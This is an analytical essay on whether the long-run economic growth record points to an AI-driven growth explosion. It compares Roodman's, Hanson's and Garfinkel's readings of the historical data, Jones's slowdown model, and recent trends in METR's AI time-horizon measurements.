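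## What the long-run record shows: acceleration, separate growth modes or a single jump

Roodman's extrapolation and Davidson's growth multipliers both assume that growth has sped up repeatedly over thousands of years. Everyone in this debate accepts that growth rose around the industrial revolution, but they disagree about the ten thousand years before that, for which most of the figures are rough guesses.

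The growth-anomaly argument does not need most of those figures. Its first premise is only that growth has been far faster in the last two centuries than in any earlier era, and no plausible error in the ancient data could overturn that. If the world economy had grown by even 1% a year from 1 CE to 1820, it would have become more than 70 million times larger. Given its size in 1820, the whole world's income in 1 CE would have been less than $10,000 a year, enough to keep about 24 people alive.

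The strangeness of modern growth is not enough to show that growth may speed up again, and researchers read the long-run record in three ways. Michael Kremer (1993) and later Roodman described growth that accelerates continuously as the economy gets bigger. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, described a few growth modes, long periods each with its own typical growth rate. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found that a single break around the industrial revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration.

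### Growth that rises with the size of the economy

Kremer's theory and Davidson's account of growth before 1880 rely on the same loop, in which more people have more ideas and better methods support more people. The loop speeds up growth because any number of people can use the same idea at once, so a better plough is worth more to a larger population.

Roodman applies the same principle to GWP. Without its random shocks and a small allowance for decay, his equation is:

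growth rate = *s* × output^*B*

Here *s* is a constant, and *B* measures how strongly the growth rate responds to the size of the economy. The table compares three values of *B*, assuming the first doubling of output takes 100 years.

| *B* | Effect of each doubling on the growth rate | Length of the second doubling | Time until output is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 100 years | Never |
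| 0.55 | Rises by 46% | 68 years | About 315 years |
| 1 | Doubles | 50 years | 200 years |

When *B* is 0, output grows exponentially, at a constant percentage rate. When *B* is 1, the growth rate is proportional to output, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 100 years, infinitely many fit into 200 years. When *B* is between 0 and 1, growth accelerates more gently, but output still reaches infinity on a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

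Kremer's population data up to 1960 give a *B* of 1.22. For GWP since 10,000 BCE, Roodman gets 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. His model includes random shocks, so it produces a range of dates for infinite output, with a median of 2047. His estimate of *B* varies from 0.43 to 0.63 depending on whether he includes data from before 10,000 BCE and whether he uses every year since 1950 or only every tenth.

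In one version of Roodman's model that starts a million years ago, the economy had only about a 2% chance of ever taking off. He suggests that either we are here to ask about it because humanity was very lucky, or the model leaves out something important. He prefers to start at 10,000 BCE, partly because language may have changed how fast people could share ideas.

From that starting date, most of the historical figures fall close to the middle of the model's predicted range. Some closeness is expected, because Roodman fitted the model to the same figures. In a comment on Garfinkel's post, he described a harder test, in which he fitted the model only to data up to 1700 and compared its forecast with output in 1820. Actual output was surprisingly high, with a p value of about 0.1, so a result that extreme should turn up about one time in ten if the model is right. This is some evidence against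 the model, but it doesn't refute it.

The model overestimates recent growth, however, putting it at nearly twice the actual rate of about 3.5%. In the equation, the growth rate is 1 divided by the product of *B* and the number of years left before infinity, so starting from the actual rate moves that date from 2047 to around 2071. Growth rose faster than the model predicted during the industrial revolution and has risen more slowly since, as one would expect if a break had interrupted a slower trend.

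### The curve that reached infinity on 13 November 2026

This kind of model has already failed once in public. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a curve with a *B* of about 1 to two thousand years of population estimates. They published it in *Science* as "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", the date on which the population would become infinite. They derived the year from the data but chose the day as a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday.

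Their curve for world population is roughly 180 billion divided by the number of years left until 2026. That gives 2.7 billion people in 1960, when there were about 3 billion, and 6.9 billion in 2000, when there were about 6.1 billion. For 2023 it gives 60 billion, but the actual figure was 8.1 billion.

In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) found that population grew at a constant rate until about 3000 BCE. Growth then accelerated slowly, along a curve that would have reached infinity in the year 3130. Around 1700 population switched to a much steeper curve that would have reached infinity in 2030. Without that switch, there would be about 800 million people today. After 2000 the data fell below the steeper curve.

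The break appears earlier in the population's growth rate than in its size. On von Foerster's curve, the growth rate in any year is 1 divided by the number of years left until the curve reaches infinity, so it should have risen from 1.5% in 1960 to 3.8% in 2000. Actual population growth peaked in the late 1960s and was down to about 1.3% by 2000. Kremer's estimate of 1.22 uses data only up to 1960, shortly before that peak.

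Yakovenko attributes the switch around 1700 to the industrial revolution and fossil fuels, but the date is too early for that. Coal did not matter much until the nineteenth century, as Garfinkel notes, and historians think crops from the Americas, especially maize and potatoes, caused much of the earlier rise in population. Yakovenko also predicts that population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030. It was already 8.06 billion in 2023 and growing by a little under 1% a year. At that rate it would pass his predicted peak around 2026.

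A curve that reaches infinity must stop matching actual growth before then, and a good fit to the past doesn't show how that will happen. Growth could keep accelerating until it meets a physical limit, or it could slow long before, as population growth did. Andrey Korotayev, who studies similar curves for the pace of technological change, interprets the date of the singularity as a turning point after which progress gradually slows. Output has begun to fall below Roodman's curve, though not as clearly as population has fallen below von Foerster's.

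### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson treats the world economy as a combination of several parts, each growing at its own constant rate. A fast-growing part can stay too small to notice for thousands of years and then quickly outgrow everything else. The world growth rate stays roughly steady while one part dominates, then rises when a faster one takes over. He fitted this model to two million years of estimated output and added the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode for comparison.

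| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | About 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | About 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | About 140 times |

If the next mode is faster than industry by one of these three ratios, the economy will double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. Hanson gives the example of a mode that first becomes noticeable in 2041 and in which the economy doubles every 2.3 weeks. Unless it met some limit, the economy would by 2047 have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

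The three answers are close together, but that precision comes from how Hanson combined the modes. In the table's model, one mode can help or hinder another. Hanson also tried adding the modes together, which fitted almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. This simpler version needs an extra mode between farming and industry, and the gaps between modes are much less regular, so the next doubling time could be anything from about three weeks to four years. An economy that doubles every four years grows by 19% a year, which is too slow to count as explosive growth by Davidson's definition.

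Hanson tested both versions by fitting them only to data up to 1900 and forecasting the twentieth century, when world output grew 37-fold. The simple sum predicted 35-fold growth, while the version that leads to a two-week doubling time predicted 22-fold. That version also gives the industrial mode a doubling time of 6.3 years, or growth of almost 12% a year. The world economy has never grown that fast, so Hanson has to say that the transition to industry is still under way.

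The model's estimate of when a new mode would arrive is even less certain. If the industrial mode lasts for as many doublings of world output as hunting or farming did, its successor should have appeared in 1976 or 1996. Using the growth of brains as the comparison instead gives 2072, and another way of counting the doublings gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. In the May 2000 version of the paper, Hanson wrote that a dramatic change within a century was likely. The abstract of a later version says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" such a change might happen.

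Roodman's more basic objection is that Hanson's model, taken literally, implies that the industrial economy already existed in miniature among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago and has been growing at its own rate ever since. Hanson's verbal explanation is more believable: a new mode becomes possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. But his equations don't include that threshold, so we can't use them to tell whether we are near the next one.

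### A single industrial break

Garfinkel tested whether the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming to the twentieth century, and found very little evidence that it did. Growth clearly rose in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but he found almost nothing to show that this continued an older trend. He leans towards explaining this rise as a "phase transition", in which something removed a barrier to growth or started a new feedback loop.

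His reasons come partly from economic historians. Robert Allen, for example, argues that expanding trade made English wages unusually high while English coal was unusually cheap, so it paid to invent machines that saved labour. Those machines led to more invention, and other countries copied them. In this account, the industrial revolution depended on conditions in England and might have come much later without them.

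The Industrial Revolution's start in Britain is a problem for Kremer's theory. China had something like 30 times as many people as Britain and was about as advanced, yet historians think it made very little technological progress while Britain was industrialising. If a larger population were the main reason for faster progress, one would expect China to have industrialised first. Garfinkel also points to North and South Korea. South Korea's economy has grown perhaps ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of its history, and population size can't explain that. The barriers that hold back some countries today may once have held back every country.

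Preindustrial growth also seems to have had different causes from modern growth. Garfinkel concludes from his reading that much of China's growth between 200 and 1800 came from new crops, newly cleared land and larger markets, not from better machines. Almost all energy came from plants that people ate, burned or fed to animals, which limited the energy supply until fossil fuels came into use.

Roodman replied that economists already count institutions and culture as part of "technology", because the term covers anything that helps a society produce more from the same inputs. A larger population may contain more societies trying different laws and customs, and others can copy what works. This broad definition makes Kremer's theory more plausible but harder to test, since almost any cause of growth counts as an idea.

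Garfinkel thinks growth before 1800 was probably messy, with a rough upper limit in each era. He finds it easy to believe that farming raised the limit, since people who keep moving can't accumulate much equipment or livestock. He sees only one break since farming began, but the start of farming may have been an earlier one.

### What the ancient figures are based on

All three readings use much of the same population data, which comes from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), a book with estimates for every part of the world. Kremer and Roodman both rely on it from 10,000 BCE, and Hanson uses it through a series by the economist Brad De Long. The rough agreement among the three about the distant past is therefore mostly a result of their shared source.

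McEvedy and Jones admitted that they had no basis for any calculation of north-west Africa's population before the nineteenth century, and that their estimates for Poland before the fourteenth relied on general ideas about how densely populated it was likely to have been. For Burma, they had one count of houses from 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871, but their estimates go back to 400 BCE. They gave more than a third of countries the same population growth between the years 1 and 1000.

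McEvedy and Jones also chose some numbers to fit the pattern they expected. They put world population in the year 1 about 100 million below the accepted figure for the year 1000, partly because this matched their idea of a steadily rising curve. A lower figure for the year 1 makes estimated growth slower before that date and faster afterwards, so any acceleration found in their data partly reflects their own assumption.

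The earliest population figures are even less reliable. Garfinkel traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. For 750,000 BCE, Hanson uses the anthropologist Kenneth Weiss's estimate of half a million people. Roodman redid the multiplication in Weiss's paper and got 9.65 million, and Weiss agreed that there was probably a mistake. If the larger number is right, there were more people then than in 10,000 BCE, so the population did not grow overall during the last 700,000 years of Hanson's hunting mode.

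Estimates of world output before 1500 largely reflect estimates of population, because ancient incomes are also guesses, mostly derived from population. Between the few early dates for which he has income figures, Roodman assumes that income rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows average income falling in the fourteenth century, although historians think survivors of the Black Death in Europe became better off. De Long instead estimated ancient incomes from population growth, using a relationship between the two that he had observed in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

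Roodman tested whether errors in the figures could change his result, using published error margins of 100% for 10,000 BCE, 75% for 1 CE and 25% for 1700. Lowering every figure in line with its margin reduced *B* to 0.49, and raising every figure increased it to 0.62. The projected date of infinite output stayed between 2043 and 2050. But this test moves all the figures in the same direction, so the ratios between neighbouring figures change little. An error in the figure for one important date could change the result more.

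How much population growth seems to have sped up before 1700 depends heavily on the estimate for the year 1. The usual estimates imply that the population grew fivefold between then and 1700. Christiano points out that at the same rate, it would have grown 13,000-fold in the ten thousand years before the year 1. The standard estimate for that earlier period is only around 40-fold, which implies that growth sped up. But if the population in the year 1 was larger than usually estimated, and only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives about 100-fold growth in the earlier period, and most of the apparent acceleration disappears. Christiano accepted that the figure for the year 1 could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

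Garfinkel looked for better evidence in archaeology. Researchers can estimate population changes by counting the remains radiocarbon-dated to each period. They often find a burst of growth in a particular region, which they usually link to the start of intensive farming. Roodman called this his favourite part of Garfinkel's work, because it suggests that growth may have come in episodes. Christiano thought that a smooth trend with random shocks would produce similar bursts, and Garfinkel gave a one in three chance that the dates are almost useless for deciding which view is right.

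### Choosing between the readings

If the ancient data can't settle the question, the answer depends heavily on which reading one initially finds more plausible. Christiano prefers continuous acceleration because it is simpler. A model with three growth modes has more numbers to adjust, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. He also thinks the main reason to believe in separate modes is the popular idea that farming and industry arrived as sudden revolutions, which depends on the same sort of guesswork Garfinkel criticises.

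Garfinkel accepted that this was fair, but he gives historians' accounts more weight than Christiano does. He listed seven ways industrial societies differ from farming ones, including energy sources, schooling, laws and attitudes to commerce. Christiano answered that a long list makes a sudden jump harder to explain, because seven separate changes at different times would produce a gradual rise. Garfinkel replied that we can see the changes happened within a few centuries of each other, even if we don't know why.

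The data since 1500 are better, and they show growth rising over several centuries, not in one step. Christiano takes this as evidence for continuous acceleration. But a single break would also look gradual in world totals, because countries industrialised at different times. In the same discussion, the economic historian Anton Howes also pointed out that a huge improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have affected total output, because nearly everyone worked in farming. World output can therefore fail to show an acceleration that has already begun in a small part of the economy.

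Roodman complained that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether *B* equals 1, although any value above 0 leads to a singularity. He also said that nobody can tell which model fits better without specifying what kind of random errors each one allows. Garfinkel agreed with both criticisms. His own rough estimate of *B*, using population data up to 1700, runs from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range excludes 1, but it is compatible with no acceleration (*B* = 0) and with nearly as much as in Roodman's model (*B* = 0.55).

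Continuous acceleration is therefore a reasonable guess about the period before 1500, not an established fact. Roodman's confident finding that *B* is large depends on including the industrial revolution, which a single break would also explain.

### What each reading supports

Continuous acceleration would help the growth-anomaly argument most. It provides a reason for growth to speed up and a rough estimate of how quickly, and it makes the steady growth of the last 150 years look like the exception. But its forecasts of recent growth have been too high, so anyone who accepts it has to explain why the acceleration stopped and why it should start again.

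In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky considers whether his argument depends on growth having accelerated continuously. His best guess is that the historical record fits continuous acceleration, though ambiguously. If the past was instead a series of growth modes, he thinks his case would be somewhat weaker but still good enough to make a future growth explosion plausible. He adds that most growth models predict explosive growth if machines can do all the work of both research and production, whatever happened in ancient history.

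Growth modes support the idea that another acceleration is possible. Garfinkel says that if growth has jumped twice, the chance of at least one more jump should be above 50%. But his figure has no deadline, so it includes even a jump in the year 5000. Predicting a jump this century also requires Hanson's assumption that the economy doubles a similar number of times in each mode before the next begins, and two of the dates he estimated this way have already passed.

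A single break is the hardest case for Karnofsky, and his note does not consider it separately. One break refutes the claim that long-run growth rates never change. It also gives some basis for estimating how often they change, but the estimate depends on whether time is measured in centuries or in doublings of world output. Suppose there has been one jump since 5000 BCE. That is one jump in 70 centuries, and Laplace's rule gives about a 3% chance of another in the next hundred years. The same period contains 15 doublings of world output. Ordinary growth would add about three more by 2100, and applying the rule to doublings gives a 30% chance of another jump by then.

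Doublings are the better unit if a larger economy makes more attempts at whatever causes a jump. That is plausible if the cause is invention in general, but less so if, as Allen's account suggests, the cause was an unusual combination of wages and coal in one country. So even the 30% figure relies on an assumption from the theories that a single break was supposed to replace.

We can also infer very little about the next change from a single break. One example isn't enough to tell whether jumps tend to be tenfold or twofold, and growth could just as well fall. One commenter on Garfinkel's post suggested that the number of transformative inventions may be limited and that people made most of them in the last 200 years. If so, the industrial revolution was the steep part of a curve that is now levelling off.

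The single-jump reading strengthens the sceptic's case for using the last 150 years to forecast this century. If the industrial revolution replaced one kind of economy with another, growth in the older kind is poor evidence about the new one, and the sceptic would expect the steady growth since then. Karnofsky could still argue that such growth cannot last another 10,000 years, because that argument doesn't depend on ancient data. But a single jump gives him little reason to think that steady growth will end by 2100.

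## Whether an unusual era makes this century unusual

Growth at today's rate must end within about 8,200 years, but a forecast for 2100 covers only the next 74 years. In his 2020 paper, MacAskill considered how much we can infer about the present from this limit, and growth was the strongest argument he found against his own conclusion.

He conceded that fast growth is a reason to go well above the very low self-sampling prior. Suppose someone thinks there is only a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth. Such growth cannot last much longer than 10,000 years, so they should think there is at least a 10% chance that the most influential time falls within the present 10,000 years. If the Earth stays habitable for a billion years, that is 10,000 times the chance given by spreading the probability evenly over that time.

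He cautions that modern growth makes our era unusual but gives no reason to favour the present century over "some future century over the coming few millennia".

### Dividing an era into centuries

The table shows the effect of spreading the probability evenly over the centuries of an era. The last column gives the Bayes factor that other evidence would need to provide to raise this century's probability to 10%.

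| Assumption about the most influential time | Chance that it is this century | Bayes factor needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely in any century of the next billion years | 1 in 10 million | 1.1 million |
| 10% likely to fall in the present 100 centuries | 0.1% | 111 |
| Certain to fall in a fast-growth era of 80 centuries | 1.25% | 9 |
| 10% likely to fall in a fast-growth era of 4 centuries | 2.5% | 4 |
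| Certain to fall in a fast-growth era of 4 centuries | 25% | None |

Fast growth therefore greatly lowers the burden of proof, but it doesn't make a dramatic century likely. If fast growth lasts for 80 centuries, each equally likely to contain the decisive time, even someone certain that the decisive time comes during that growth should give this century only a 1.25% chance.

The length of the fast-growth era matters as much as the 10%. If a sceptic expects growth to fade within a few hundred years, then on that view this century is a much larger part of the era. But the sceptic also has less reason to think the decisive time will fall in such a short era at all.

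These figures are for the single most influential time, but AI could be transformative without making this century the most influential. An era could contain several changes on the scale of the industrial revolution. If ten of them were scattered at random over 80 centuries, any given century would have about a 12% chance of containing at least one. The era would have to contain nearly 90 for that chance to reach two-thirds, Karnofsky's estimate for transformative AI by 2100.

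MacAskill's second caveat is only about how much good altruists can do. Those with very long-term plans may have less influence when growth is fast, because changing technology keeps disrupting their plans.

### Counting inventions instead of years

The chance of a decisive event may vary between centuries with the pace of invention. MacAskill suggests that the future could depend on how people handle a few technologies, such as AI or especially dangerous weapons. In a period of rapid progress, people are "moving faster through the space of all technological inventions", so they are more likely to reach one of these technologies in any given century.

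World output is a rough measure of that pace. The years from 1950 to 2019 make up 1% of the time since 5000 BCE but contain a quarter of the doublings in output. If every doubling brings the same chance of finding a critical technology, a century of growth at the post-1950 rate is more than 30 times as likely to produce one as an average century before 1950.

Today's fast growth is a good reason to favour this century over the Bronze Age, but not over the twenty-fifth century if growth is just as fast then. An economy growing at 2% a year for 8,200 years doubles 234 times, and just under three of those doublings, or 1.2%, happen in the next hundred years. That is also the next century's share of the 82 centuries, because every century has the same number of doublings when the growth rate is constant. This century's share rises only if the growth rate changes.

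| Future growth | Doublings still to come | Share in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year until the physical limit | 234 | 1.2% |
| 2% a year now, with the rate halving every century | About 4 | 50% |
| An explosion that reaches the limit by 2100 | 234 | 100% |

A forecaster can't use the 100% as evidence for an explosion, since that figure depends on assuming that one happens. The 50% is more interesting because it comes from a gradual slowdown. But an economy with only four doublings left might never reach the critical technology. If that technology is equally likely to lie anywhere along the 234 doublings, an economy slowing in this way has less than a 1% chance of reaching it in the next hundred years. If it lies somewhere within the next ten doublings, an economy growing steadily at 2% a year has about a 29% chance.

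The argument therefore depends on how far away the critical technology is, which we can't learn from the growth record. Fast growth gives people who already think powerful AI is a few doublings away reason to expect it sooner, but someone who thinks it is a hundred doublings away can accept everything MacAskill says about pace and still expect an uneventful century.

Output is also a questionable measure of invention, because part of each doubling in output comes from population growth. MacAskill notes that the American economy grew by about 50% in twenty years without using any more energy, so someone who measured progress by energy use would have seen none.

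### How growth could end quietly

The best-developed theory of a slowdown is based on the fact that ideas are getting harder to find. Davidson points out that the number of researchers has grown exponentially for about 80 years, while frontier growth has stayed constant. In semi-endogenous growth models, each 1% improvement in technology takes more research than the one before.

Charles Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, uses a simple version of such a model:

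growth rate of knowledge = *α* × *N*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

*N* is the number of people, *A* is the stock of knowledge and *α* is a constant. *λ* measures how much extra people add to the flow of ideas, and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Case studies suggest that *β* is about 3 if *λ* is 1, so each time knowledge doubles, it takes eight times as many people to keep it growing at the same rate. If income per person rises in step with knowledge, the population has to grow by 3% a year for incomes to grow by 1%.

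Countries can make up for slower population growth by moving a larger share of their workers into research, but only for a while, because that share can't exceed 100%. In the long run, economic growth in the model depends on a growing population.

Rich countries are heading towards population decline. A stable population needs slightly more than two children per woman, and the average for high-income countries was 1.7 in the 2019 United Nations figures that Jones used. Deaths already exceeded births in Japan, Germany, Italy and Spain.

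In Jones's model, if the population shrinks by 1% a year and income per person initially grows by 1% a year, income growth falls below 0.4% within fifty years and below 0.2% within a century. Incomes eventually level off at 60–90% above their starting point, while the population dwindles towards zero. He calls this the "Empty Planet". Incomes would level off even if ideas did not get harder to find, though at 170% above their starting point. With a constant population, people would keep having ideas and incomes would rise without limit, though more and more slowly.

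Jones's calculation starts with a population that is already falling, but the world's is still growing by a little under 1% a year. He also acknowledges that groups with large families might become a larger share of the population and reverse the decline. The model is therefore better evidence that economic growth will slow this century than that it will soon stop.

This century could be important even if growth fades without anyone noticing a turning point, because people alive today could still decide the long-run outcome. In another version of the model, where families choose how many children to have, a society that adopts the best policies early enough reaches an "Expanding Cosmos", in which population and incomes both keep rising. A society that waits too long ends up on the Empty Planet even if it then adopts the best policies.

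### Why an anomaly might fade

Karnofsky takes the strangeness of modern growth as a reason to expect more strangeness, but it could just as easily be a reason to expect a return to normal. Whether an unusual state will fade depends on whether its causes are temporary. A river at a record height can be expected to fall, because the rain that raised it will stop. But a twelve-year-old who is taller than ever before won't shrink back to their average childhood height.

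Some causes of modern growth are clearly temporary. Population growth has been slowing for more than fifty years, and the share of people who do research can't rise forever. MacAskill calls the last 250 years "a historical anomaly, which could well slow into the future", and cites evidence that frontier growth is already slowing.

Other causes of an unusual period may last. Growth has stayed well above its preindustrial level for two centuries, a long time for a temporary disturbance, and people keep most of what they have learned when learning slows. But a lasting stock of knowledge sustains high incomes, not fast growth. The strangeness of the recent period fits both explanations Davidson considers possible, that it is a transition from past acceleration to a future slowdown or that it is a pause in a longer acceleration.

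### When exponentials become S-curves

A common reply to forecasts of rapid AI progress is that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids, S-shaped curves that look exponential at first and then flatten as they approach a ceiling. Scott Alexander answered this in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). He accepts that it is true but points out that it gives no indication of when the curve will bend.

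The limits to economic growth are a good example. Suppose output follows an S-curve that starts at 2% growth a year and reaches half its ceiling after 8,200 years. After 8,000 years, the economy would still be growing by 1.96% a year. A sceptic who expects growth to slow this century needs a reason to think the ceiling is much nearer, and the slogan doesn't give one.

Alexander lists forecasters who predicted too early that a trend would level off. The United Nations kept predicting this for falling birth rates, and energy forecasters kept predicting it for new solar power. His favourite example comes from AI. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve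 to METR's figures and found that growth had already started to slow in June 2025. An S-curve is at half its final height when growth starts to slow, so theirs implied that horizons would never exceed about twice their mid-2025 level.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported in March that time horizons had kept rising. METR estimated about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The second estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she thought that prediction was much too conservative.

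The exponential trend has held up since then, at least on tasks that a computer can check. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tried several ways of allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times, and none changed the doubling time by more than 10%. Progress is weaker on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

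Alexander is a little unfair to Ge and colleagues, who said they were not trying to make a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth was plausible. They also make a more interesting argument than the curve he mocks, treating AI capability as several technologies multiplied together, each with its own S-curve. They prove that such a product keeps growing rapidly as long as new technologies take over from old ones, and levels off after the last. Air speed records, Alexander's own example, rose in a similar way as propellers gave way to turbojets and other engines, then stopped at about 3,500 km/h. Two centuries of economic growth may also consist of many S-curves, in which case future growth depends on whether more inventions are coming, which a smooth trend can't show.

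### How long a trend should last

When nobody understands what drives a trend, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, which says that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He dates the current era of AI progress to 2019, so he expects about seven more years. By the same rule, the chance that it ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%. He thinks anyone who expects an earlier end should explain what is wrong with this default or offer a better model.

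This argument works well against people who think the curve must bend now, but it helps less with forecasting the rest of the century. By the same formula, the AI trend has about a 9% chance of lasting until 2100. Steady economic growth has a much better chance because it is much older. If it is about 200 years old, the formula gives it a 73% chance of lasting until 2100, a little more than the two in three that Laplace's rule gives for 150 years of frontier growth.

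Lindy's law also implies that the physical limit adds little. It gives growth only a 2.4% chance of lasting another 8,200 years, so the limit set by the number of atoms in the galaxy rules out futures that were already unlikely. Excluding them raises the chance that growth of a few percent a year ends by 2100 from 27.0% to 27.7%.

If growth is equally likely to end in any of the next 8,200 years, the chance that it ends in the next 74 is only 0.9%, far below the 27% that Lindy's law gives. The even spread makes the year 9000 as likely an end date as next year, while Lindy's law makes early dates much more likely. Karnofsky's argument about atoms shows only that growth must end at some point, so it can't settle which is right. Lindy's law seems more reasonable for a trend that is only 200 years old. But the 27% comes from the youth of the trend, not from the impossibility of its lasting 10,000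 years, and it includes the chance that growth slows down as well as the chance that it explodes.

### The odds of each ending

Writers who agree that modern growth is an anomaly disagree about how it will end. Karnofsky leans towards explosive growth and MacAskill, in 2020, towards a slowdown. The economist Wim Naudé (2023), in *Melancholy Hues*, calls the growth of the last 0.08% of human history "an anomalous event" and concludes that societal collapse is inevitable. He thinks societies should manage the collapse to limit the harm, and that a new kind of economy might then emerge.

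Naudé's conclusion doesn't follow from the limits to growth alone, because an economy could stop growing without collapsing. He also has to show that people are already using more than the planet can sustain and that neither cleaner growth nor deliberately shrinking the economy will fix this. He acknowledges that such predictions have a poor record. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Famine deaths instead fell from about 50 per 100,000 people in the 1960s to 0.5 in the 2010s.

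The growth record can't rule out a collapse either. World output shrank in the fourteenth century and recovered, but nobody would be left to study a record that ended in extinction. For most of the period the data cover, people also had no weapons that could destroy civilisation. A collapse might not be permanent, though. MacAskill thinks survivors would very likely rebuild, because people invented farming independently in several places and plenty of coal remains. One American mine has more recoverable coal than the whole world burned between 1770 and 1830.

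The long rise in growth points towards an explosion, but the long pauses within it point towards stagnation. Theories of growth give a clearer prediction that, without a new source of researchers, slowing population growth should slow income growth too. If AI never becomes able to do the work of a top remote professional, Davidson thinks slow growth is most likely, with a probability of about 65%. If it does, his figures imply a 60% chance of an explosion.

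## Why an unusual economy does not single out AI

Davidson expects either slow growth or an explosion, depending on AI. The growth record is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from something other than that record. A chart of world output shows when growth sped up but not why. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky quotes Hanson's forecast of a new growth mode within a century. The forecast includes a doubling time for the economy but no cause for the change. Von Foerster's group used a similar curve in 1960 to warn of overpopulation.

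### The missing premise

A forecaster who starts from the growth record needs a second probability before reaching any conclusion about AI:

chance of AI-driven explosive growth = chance of explosive growth × chance that AI causes it, if it happens

The numbers below are invented. In this example, three people study the same history and agree on a 30% chance of explosive growth by 2100.

| View of the cause | Chance that AI is the cause | Chance of AI-driven explosive growth |
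|---|---|---|
| AI is one of six equally likely candidates | 17% | 5% |
| AI is as likely as all the others together | 50% | 15% |
| Almost nothing except AI could do it | 95% | 29% |

The three agree completely about the past, but the last is almost six times as confident as the first that AI will cause explosive growth.

Multiplying in this order can also lead a forecaster to count the same evidence twice. Someone who thinks almost nothing except AI could make growth explode must already have used a forecast of AI to arrive at the 30%, so they can't then count progress in AI as a separate reason to believe that figure. Starting from AI is safer. The forecaster multiplies the chance that capable AI arrives in time by the chance that it then makes growth explode, and adds the chance that growth explodes without it.

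Davidson's estimates imply a 27% chance (45% × 60%) of a growth explosion with AI and about a 1% chance (55% × 2%) of one without it. AI therefore accounts for about 96% of the total probability. If he had used 10%, which he also considers reasonable, instead of 2%, AI would still account for 83%.

To reach his 45%, he gives 70% of the weight to Cotra's work on when enough computing power will be affordable, and 15% each to a survey of AI researchers and his own study of comparable technologies. He gives no weight to the long-run growth record. But the 60% depends partly on history, through a theory of why growth sped up.

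Hanson explains why such a theory has to be a good one in Overcoming Bias' *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*. He counts perhaps five jumps in growth, including the growth of genomes and animal brains before humans. But if thousands of factors affect growth, there are millions of possible feedback loops between them. For example, denser cities should produce more innovation, which can make buildings taller and cities denser still. Almost none of these loops has made growth jump, so being able to describe one is very weak evidence that it will. Hanson was criticising the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which intelligent machines design more intelligent ones, and he asked its supporters for "strong additional arguments", which supporters of any other proposed cause of a jump also need.

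### What a rival to AI would have to do

In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson narrowed the list of candidates by looking at how much of the economy each could affect. He pointed out that energy, farming, mining, transport and construction are each only a small percentage of a rich economy. Even radical nanotechnology would do little more than make manufacturing equipment cheaper, and manufacturing was less than 10% of American output. Wages, by contrast, were about two-thirds of all income.

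Rough arithmetic supports him. Suppose an invention makes a tenth of the economy's output free, people want no more of it than before, and displaced workers move to other jobs. Total output would rise by 11%, as much as explosive growth would add in five months. If energy takes 5% of spending, making it free would add as much as about ten weeks of explosive growth.

People would probably buy more of something that became much cheaper. But if they kept spending a tenth of their income on it, a tenfold fall in its price would still raise output by only 26%. Labour accounts for two-thirds of income, so a tenfold improvement in labour would raise output 4.6-fold.

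This test is too strict on its own because it uses each industry's present size. Mechanised spinning was a tiny part of the British economy in 1770, and in Hanson's model every growth mode starts out too small to notice. Cheap energy or better factories could matter far more than their share suggests if they made it easier to produce more of everything, including more power stations and factories. But Hanson notes that factories can already double the stock of physical capital in a few weeks or months. The economy grows more slowly than that because new machines are of little use without people to work with them, so a better factory would speed up a step that is already fast.

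Renewed population growth would supply more workers, but slowly. Davidson mentions artificial wombs and the possibility that everyone might have as many children as they can. If every woman had eight surviving children and a generation lasted 25 years, the population would quadruple each generation, growing 5.7% a year. Artificial wombs would replace pregnancy but not the twenty years of upbringing and education that follow.

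Biological enhancement of intelligence has the same delay if it works by altering embryos. Davidson recognises that it could speed up its own development, since cleverer people would make faster progress in biotechnology. But for the economy to grow by 30% a year with a constant population, each generation would have to be about 700 times as productive as its parents. Drugs or implants for adults would work sooner, though each enhanced adult would still be only one worker. Enhancement might therefore affect growth mainly by helping people invent something else, such as AI.

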